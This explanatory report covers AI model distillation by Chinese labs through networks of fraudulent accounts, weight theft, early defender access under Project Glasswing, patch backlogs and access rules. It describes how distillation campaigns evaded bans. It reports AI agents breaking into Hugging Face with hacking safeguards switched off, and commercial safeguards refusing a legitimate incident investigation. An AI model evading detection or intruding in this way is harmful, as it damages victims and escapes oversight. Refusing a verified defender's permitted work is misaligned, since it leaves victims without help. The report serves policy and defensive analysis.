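Distillation transfers part of a stronger model's behaviour to another model. A developer sends the stronger model many requests, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to create practice tasks, or to grade its own model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, computing power for the training, and access to the stronger model.

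Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese AI companies get access through resellers that spread requests over networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

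Anthropic published figures for three companies in February 2026 and gave US senators figures for a fourth, Alibaba, in June:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, harmless answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
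| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The first three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June. That works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day but only 26 per account, which a busy ordinary customer could send. To find such a campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests.

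Anthropic says it traced the requests through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, in a memo of 12 February, of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security notes that Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since December, and ThePrint lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the seven. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused the four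 companies in the table, as well as StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5.

Distillation also works for small, specialised models. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that researchers linked to the Chinese military were distilling American models into small ones that they could run on their own computers, where no American company could cut off their access.

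### The replies

The most specific dispute is over Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had only 15 days to produce a frontier model, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

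Xia's reply does not rule out distillation. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, so Moonshot may have had about five weeks to distill the model. A developer can also add distilled examples in the last stage of training, after the longest and most expensive part. But Xia's timeline makes it implausible that K3 got most of its ability from Fable.

Evidence from K3 itself is ambiguous. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked this up from older Claude models or from Claude conversations posted online, so it is weak evidence that K3 learned from Fable. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the claims, and some pointed to K3's technical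 innovations. The Chinese government has called such accusations groundless.

American companies disagree with one another too. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter on 24 July asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. Kratsios makes a similar distinction in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), where he calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objects only to large-scale, covert copying.

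Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip export limits. Meta openly used distillation to train its Muse Glimmer model. Sequoia Capital adds that Western laboratories distill Chinese models, which is easy when the weights are open.

### How much did distillation help?

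SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 analysis by an American think tank, puts Anthropic's total at no fewer than 44.8 million exchanges. SCSP warns that these are a provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. It also compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, with approximate values that it read off a chart:

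| Date | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |

SCSP does not treat the narrowing gap as proof that distillation worked, because Chinese engineers also made real advances. The dates are another reason for doubt. The gap shrank by 23 points up to January 2025, but the US agencies trace the distillation campaigns back only to late 2024. The gap then widened during 2025, when the campaigns were supposedly fully under way. Distillation could still have kept it from widening further, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

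The amount of copied data also suggests that copying plays a limited role. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while developers train frontier models on trillions. A model cannot learn most of what it knows from a few billion tokens, but it could learn to plan tasks or use tools better, which are the skills Anthropic says the companies wanted.

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Testing this would mean training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have what this requires.

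### Imitation and long tasks

Imitation may help more with short questions than with long tasks. A student model learns mostly from examples in which its teacher did well. On a long task, the student eventually makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made. This puts it in a situation its examples do not cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step and never returns once it has left. On average, it will spend about half a step off the path in a 10-step task and almost five in a 32-step task, so a task about three times as long leads to about nine times as many steps off the path. In general, if the chance of leaving at each step is a small ε, the expected number of steps off the path in a T-step task is roughly εT²/2. A student that could correct each mistake immediately would spend only about εT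 steps off the path.

Copied answers also leave out most of the reasoning behind them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Such a reconstruction can sound sensible but differ from how the model reached the answer.

A distiller can reduce these problems by having its own model attempt long tasks and using the stronger model to grade the attempts. The weaker model then learns from its own mistakes. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek used Claude for grading and that Alibaba targeted long tasks, Chinese developers already know about this method.

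Kimi K3's results fit the idea that imitation is weaker on long tasks. SCSP reports that K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index, close to Fable 5's 163. But in "The Last Ones", a long simulated attack, K3 completed on average only about 60% as many steps as the strongest American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a different explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any answers Moonshot copied from Claude would contain little about hacking. If this were the main cause, models from other companies accused of copying should also be worse at hacking than at everything else, but CAISI found the opposite for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

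K3's results may have nothing to do with copying. K3 did about as well on the range as Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so an ordinary lag explains its score quite well. A better test of imitation would use long tasks in fields where Anthropic does not block requests, such as ordinary programming.

The White House claimed in April that distilled models match the originals only "on select benchmarks". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM 5.1's hacking ability as an example.

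### Stealing the weights

Theft transfers the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer's filters would hide from a distiller. The thief still needs advanced chips to run the model and has to build a scaffold. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that a frontier training run cost almost $1 billion, so a thief could save a lot of money. They add that a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to steal an internal model, because the models on sale are already months old.

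A thief who can send data out at one gigabit per second can steal a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. If the developer allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the servers that hold the weights, the same theft takes 100 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice it.

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for developers of frontier models, based on the attackers each level should stop:

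| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states, in ordinary operations |
| SL5 | Leading states, in their top-priority operations |

SL5 includes measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. Delaney and Acharya argue that no company could afford it alone. Completely isolated networks would also slow research and put off engineers who are used to a more open workplace.

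Outsiders cannot tell which security level each developer has reached. Delaney and Acharya cite one public statement, in which Google said its framework had "been aligned with RAND SL2", from the document it published with its Gemini 2.5 model in 2025. That level should be enough against an opportunistic hacker but not against a determined criminal gang or a state. Google and other developers may have improved their security since then.

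The breaches that Delaney and Acharya describe gave outsiders design information and model access, which are less valuable than weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A developer can revoke leaked access as soon as it finds out, but it can't take back weights that someone has copied.

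### Copying scaffolds and methods

A scaffold is ordinary software, so it is the easiest part of an agent to copy. ARTEX, for example, had more than 130 variants within five months of its publication. Anyone who copies a scaffold still needs a model, tools and people who can keep the system running.

A competitor can copy a method without seeing the code. A good programmer may be able to build something similar from a published description of how one agent looks for flaws while another checks them. Secrecy slows copying, but simple ideas are hard to keep secret because engineers often move between companies and take what they know with them.

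A system's details take longer to copy than its main idea. A team that had read about Team Atlanta's winning design in the AI Cyber Challenge would still have had to find out for itself what breaks when the system runs for six days. A copied scaffold may also have been designed around one model's behavior and work badly with another model.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models capable of serious hacking were "months away" from broad availability. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence officer summarises the concern that such models would let someone without expertise coordinate a complex break-in and give mid-level criminal groups abilities that had belonged to advanced states.

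According to the article, outside experts who examined the models disputed that these were a completely new kind of threat. The agencies also conceded that the main remedy was a familiar one, which is for organisations to install security updates faster and control who has access to what.

The agencies were right about the timing, at least for attacks on weak targets. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights five weeks after the warning, and K3 could already complete "The Last Ones", though not reliably. K3 lacked the most advanced exploit-writing skills, and no model available for download had them yet.

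Later events also support the experts. Storm-0940's attacks with ARTEX in the autumn were mostly attempts to sign in to accounts. Better passwords and access controls would have helped against them with or without AI.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The Five Eyes warned that many people would soon reach a certain level of ability. In June, Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, said that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier capabilities. That is a much stronger claim, because Chinese developers would have to catch up with competitors who keep improving.

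Suppose that a follower is L months behind and makes r months' worth of the leader's progress every month. It will reach the leader's present level in L/r months. It will draw level with the leader only after L/(r − 1) months, and only if r is greater than 1. For a follower that starts six months behind:

| Follower's pace, compared with the leader's | Time to reach the leader's present level | Time to catch up with the leader |
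| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | Never |
| 1 | 6 months | Never |
| 1.25 | 4.8 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 12 months |

A follower that is slower than the leader still reaches today's frontier in under eight months. That is good enough for a criminal who wants to break into small companies with poor security, but a state whose opponents defend themselves with the newest models has to stay close to the frontier. The capability a criminal needs also rises a little, because some companies fix their weaknesses while the criminal waits.

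A thief who steals the newest model matches the leader only until the next release, which could come in less than two months at the pace of early 2026. Distillers have to start again with each new model, as MiniMax did. Neither thieves nor distillers can overtake the leader without doing their own research.

Actors who will never train a model also benefit when prices fall. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a criminal pays the same prices per try, succeeds once in 20 tries and earns $5,000 from each success. The criminal earns $250 per try on average, so they would lose money at the old price and make money at the new one, even with the same success rate.

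AISI ran these models without their hacking safeguards, so a criminal could not buy the same service. Downloadable models have no such barrier, and the hardware needed to run a model of a given ability is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a gaming computer will have the abilities of today's best models within about a year.

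## Does early access for defenders work?

Early access has helped large software companies find more flaws, but there is no good evidence yet that it has reduced attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not offer to the public. Over the next six months, 13 participating firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access. Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, and by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

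### Using a head start for repairs

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", which means controlling who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. IAPS, the think tank that published the paper, wants low-risk abilities to spread as widely as possible and suggests controlled distribution for medium-risk ones, with priority for certain defenders.

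Attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws. If a defender finds a flaw first and repairs it, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the repair, however good their tools become later. A lead of a few months can therefore have a lasting benefit, but only if defenders complete four steps before attackers get a similar model:

1. Defenders find the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
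2. They report each flaw to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write a fix and publish it.
4. Users install the fix.

Failures compound across the four steps. If each step succeeds for 80% of the flaws or systems that reach it, the four together protect only about 41% (0.8⁴).

The argument is strongest for software, because a developer can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. It is weaker for biology, because a laboratory with early access to a biology model might design a vaccine sooner but would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

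### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the largest known trial of differential access, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

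In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, it began moving the members into a broader programme for vetted security professionals.

Mythos Preview found some flaws that people and automated tools had missed for decades. A 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

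By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because developers normally keep the details of a flaw private until users have had time to install a fix.

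Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, including some that other Claude models had found. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. But Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings after such a review. It had sent another 3,225 without one, so those may include false alarms.

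Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May version of the dashboard to a security mailing list, which makes it possible to measure progress:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

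The share of reported flaws with a fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed tripled. Maintainers fixed about three a day over this period, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

In May, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already addressed the first point in its own update, explaining that most reports were still within the 90 days developers usually get to prepare a fix. That explanation was fair in May but no longer is. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have no known fix more than five months later.

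Not all of these are dangerous. Some reports were probably wrong, some flaws are too minor to be worth fixing, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 fixes, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger.

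Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design fixes. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, but that figure dates from May and probably covers only flaws already fixed by then, which would exclude the slowest cases.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla used a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms the total and lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

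Mozilla groups its internal discoveries together in its public advisories, so these flaws appear under only three entries. Those entries cover 316 bugs because they include some that Mozilla found by other means. Mozilla has published detailed reports for only a small sample, so the figure of 271 is still its own count.

Mozilla built its system for finding and managing bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, before switching to Mythos Preview. Its engineers wrote a scaffold that prompted a model to look for a bug in a particular part of the code and write a test that triggered it. Requiring a test filtered out most false alarms. The engineers also set up a process for removing duplicates, assigning the bugs and shipping the fixes.

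In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects have that many people available, and Mozilla can also update most users' copies of Firefox automatically. Its experience is therefore close to a best-case scenario for early access.

Mozilla rates bugs by how the program fails, without building an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could have taken over the browser with that bug alone. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws. Mythos made finding bugs faster, but Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

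After one round of repairs, a newer model can still find flaws in a program. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. Defenders would need early access to each new generation of models to keep their lead.

### Comparing firms with and without access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on the effects of access across many companies. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms make a useful comparison group because Anthropic had barred them from all its models since September 2025, so none could join later.

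Mosk counted the flaws that each firm disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026. Glasswing firms are much larger and disclosed far more flaws to begin with, so he compared growth rates instead of totals. He also removed changes that affected every firm in the same month, which left the extra growth at Glasswing firms after they got access.

That extra growth was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, or about 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). The margin of error is wide, from roughly 46% to 228%. For a typical Glasswing firm, the increase meant about 36 more disclosed flaws a month, on top of 29 before. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most.

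Measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%, and the usual margin of error includes zero. This weakens the main result less than it might seem to, because the two estimates cover different periods. Some of the non-Chinese firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so Mosk had to end that comparison in May.

| Comparison group | Period after launch | Extra growth in disclosures |
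| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firms | April to September | 120% |
| Chinese firms | First month of access | 27% |
| Chinese firms | Second month of access | 68% |
| Large non-Chinese firms | April and May | 40% |

The results against both groups are similar in the first two months, so the shorter period could explain most of the drop from 120% to 40%. Confirming this would require data from later months.

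Anthropic's choice of participants is a bigger problem. It picked some of the world's most important software companies, which might have been about to find many more flaws anyway. Mosk checked for this in two ways. The two groups had not clearly diverged in the months before access, and he found no effect when he tested a launch date one year earlier. These checks make a gradual difference between the groups less likely, but they can't rule out something else that helped large American firms in the same spring. One possibility is OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had a limited release shortly after Mythos, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

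Before getting access to Mythos, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month. Afterwards they found 32 a month, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But these internal finds made up only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, roughly tripled. The 120% increase therefore probably reflects better public AI tools and extra attention to these companies as well as access to Mythos.

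### Did attackers do worse?

Mosk found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws in Glasswing firms' products after the launch. The share exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4%, and it fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of flaws exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month across all Glasswing firms.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any benefit to users. If 13 firms disclose 29 flaws each and attackers exploit 6.5 of the total, the share is 1.7%. If the firms disclose twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves.

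The extra repairs may still have been useful. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used in those months. The repaired flaws might have mattered only later, when attackers had better models. Mosk's counts are also too small to show a moderate change in either direction.

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs, at least for the flaws that firms fixed and disclosed. Glasswing firms repaired flaws reported by one steady outside source as fast as before. But flaws that a company finds and leaves on a waiting list don't appear in this data. Mosk's result implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. A large hidden backlog is quite possible, although the two figures cover different groups of organisations and one public entry can stand for many bugs, as it does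 at Mozilla.

### How a six-month lead can run out

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Six months is therefore a reasonable lead to assume in an example.

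Suppose defenders have 26 weeks. They spend 6 weeks finding the flaws in a program and 4 weeks checking and reporting them. The maintainers need 2 weeks to write the fixes, which matches Anthropic's average. This leaves 14 weeks for installation.

Users don't all install a fix on the same day. If half of the remaining systems install it every h weeks, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is

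2^(−(T − d)/h),

where T is the length of the lead and d is the week in which the fix comes out. The table shows the result for fixes that come out after 12 weeks, as planned, and after 20 weeks, because the reports had to wait in a queue.

| Time for half the remaining systems to install | Exposed at week 26, fix out in week 12 | Exposed at week 26, fix out in week 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 0.8% | 13% |
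| 7 weeks | 25% | 55% |
| 14 weeks | 50% | 74% |
| 28 weeks | 71% | 86% |

The installation times are assumptions. A browser that updates itself might take less time than the first row, while a hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment could easily take longer than the last.

A better model does little to solve this problem. In a hypothetical program, half of the systems still without the fix install it every 14 weeks, and 50% of systems are still exposed at week 26. If AI cut the time to find the flaws from 6 weeks to 1, that share would fall to 39%. If owners installed fixes twice as fast instead, it would fall to 25%.

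A shorter lead makes finding and fixing more important, because the lead may end before users have had any real chance to install the fixes. With a lead of 13 weeks, users have only one week to install them, and 95% of these systems are still exposed when the lead ends. The lead could realistically be this short, since public models caught up with Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" within about three months.

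The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws is more effective than limiting access to the best tools. The example supports its emphasis on patching, but the two strategies are compatible, because limited access is meant to give people time to patch.

### Organisations that are left out

About 200 organisations had been invited to join Glasswing by June, but Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Chatham House warned that most of the world had no access. In Lawfare, the researchers who coined the term "differential access" argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most.

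These organisations may also become more attractive targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI could remove this limit. Attackers may find it worth spending a few dollars on an agent to hack a small charity that would never have justified an afternoon of a skilled hacker's time.

Anthropic replies that Glasswing protects people who never use the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small business gets the fix with its next update. Anthropic chose its new partners partly on this basis, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

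Some of the benefit may also have spread to other software through outside researchers. Mosk followed researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' products before the launch. After it, they reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers who had not specialised in them, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. They had apparently moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos.

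But none of this fixes a weak password, a badly configured server or a program a company wrote for itself. In the documented attacks on Taiwan's government and on Microsoft's cloud customers, the agents relied heavily on such weaknesses. Small organisations need help with these problems too, and most of that help doesn't require a restricted model. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool that uses Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. These repairs were much faster than the open-source ones, mainly because companies were fixing their own code. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

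### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face had a different problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. Its security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried frontier models through commercial services. The team had to send the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

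The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and used it to work out the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the passwords in the log inside the company. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun this work with open-source models when the two companies got in touch.

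The restrictions therefore delayed the victim of an attack, while the attacking agents ran with their hacking safeguards switched off. Hugging Face called this an asymmetry but said it was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best closed models, but this mattered little for Hugging Face's log analysis. Reading a long log and sorting its entries is much easier than breaking into a hardened network, so a weaker model that does the work can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The gap would probably have mattered more if Hugging Face had been searching for unknown flaws.

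Access programmes for verified defenders are meant to prevent this kind of refusal. They help only if a company has joined before an attack, because applying takes time that the victim of a break-in doesn't have. Running a large open-weight model is only a partial solution for small organisations. Hugging Face already had the necessary hardware and specialists, which many victims would have to find during an emergency.

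### Fixes that guide attackers

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. They compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and work out how to attack systems that still run the old version. AI makes this easier, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed.

For anyone slow to install updates, the deadline may therefore arrive well before attackers have a model as good as Mythos. Suppose again that half of the remaining systems install a fix every seven weeks. A 2017 study cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that developing an exploit took about three weeks on average. An attacker who takes that long to turn a published fix into an exploit will find 74% of the systems still exposed, while one who needs a day will find 99% exposed.

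Developers try to reduce this risk by holding back details. They usually wait about 45 days after a fix is available before describing the flaw publicly, and Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months. This helps less with open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code.

If attackers are likely to find a flaw themselves, fixing it is better than leaving it alone, because the fix protects the people who install it. Mosk's results are mildly reassuring. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with published exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number exploited in attacks did not rise noticeably. Only five of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed in the months around the launch had their first known attack within 90 days after disclosure. Attackers may have had more flaws than they had time to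 use. Agents could remove that limit, so the results from 2026 may not hold once attackers have better models.

Some precautions require no early access and protect a system even before its owner installs a fix. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second login step besides the password, and thorough logs that help defenders spot an intruder.

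## Who decides who may use a frontier model, and can the rules be enforced?

The developer of a closed-weight model normally decides who may use it, but the US government has shown that it can overrule that decision within hours. In June 2026, its ban on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Such rules work because the model runs on computers that the developer controls, but they are much harder to enforce against someone using a false identity. American rules cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or stop a Chinese company from building its own.

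Companies and governments control access in four main ways:

| Instrument | Who decides | Test | What they monitor | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company vetting | The developer | Identity, purpose and risk | Customers' use of the model | OpenAI's overview mentions none |
| US government preview | The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but developers can decline to take part | Classified test of hacking ability | The model, before release | None under the order |
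| US export licence | The Commerce Department | Risk to national security, with no published threshold in June 2026 | Who has access | The courts |
| Duties for internal use | Mostly the developer | The developer's own risk assessment | In California, summaries of those assessments | The courts, against a fine |

### How companies vet their users

OpenAI publishes fairly detailed admission rules for Daybreak, its programme for defenders. OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Organisations may have to describe their security work and what they want the models for. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general.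 Signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI also leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for particular staff or projects.

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, the higher tier. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a check of the organisation's security setup, which includes a list of the internet addresses that may send requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer requests from individuals with Blue approval, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol applies the standard safeguards to them. For work that those safeguards block, an independent researcher is therefore at least one model version behind a company with Red approval.

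OpenAI's overview of the programme doesn't mention a way to appeal a rejected application, although approved customers can ask support to review a request that the safeguards wrongly blocked. Criteria such as an applicant's value to cybersecurity in general leave OpenAI a lot of discretion and give a rejected applicant few specifics to dispute.

Vetting can also admit criminals and reject honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. Checks that stop 90% of the criminals and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants would admit 10 criminals and shut out 495 honest people. Stricter checks that stop 99% of the criminals but reject 20% of the honest applicants would admit one criminal and shut out 1,980 honest people. OpenAI can still catch criminals after admission by watching what they do, which makes looser checks easier to justify than for a downloadable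 model. In August, OpenAI planned to strengthen its barriers against unauthorised users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

Some people will use these models without applying to OpenAI, because a separate partner programme lets approved security vendors build the models into their products, with added safeguards. A small company can benefit from the model by buying the product, but OpenAI then depends more on the vendor to notice misuse.

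Anthropic sets different access rules for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they share one underlying model. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The June announcement describes what the partners may use Mythos for, but gives no application criteria or appeal procedure. Anthropic also monitors Fable 5, the public version, and keeps its customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

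### The government's 30-day preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

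A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence, and it gives companies no new right to challenge a decision in court.

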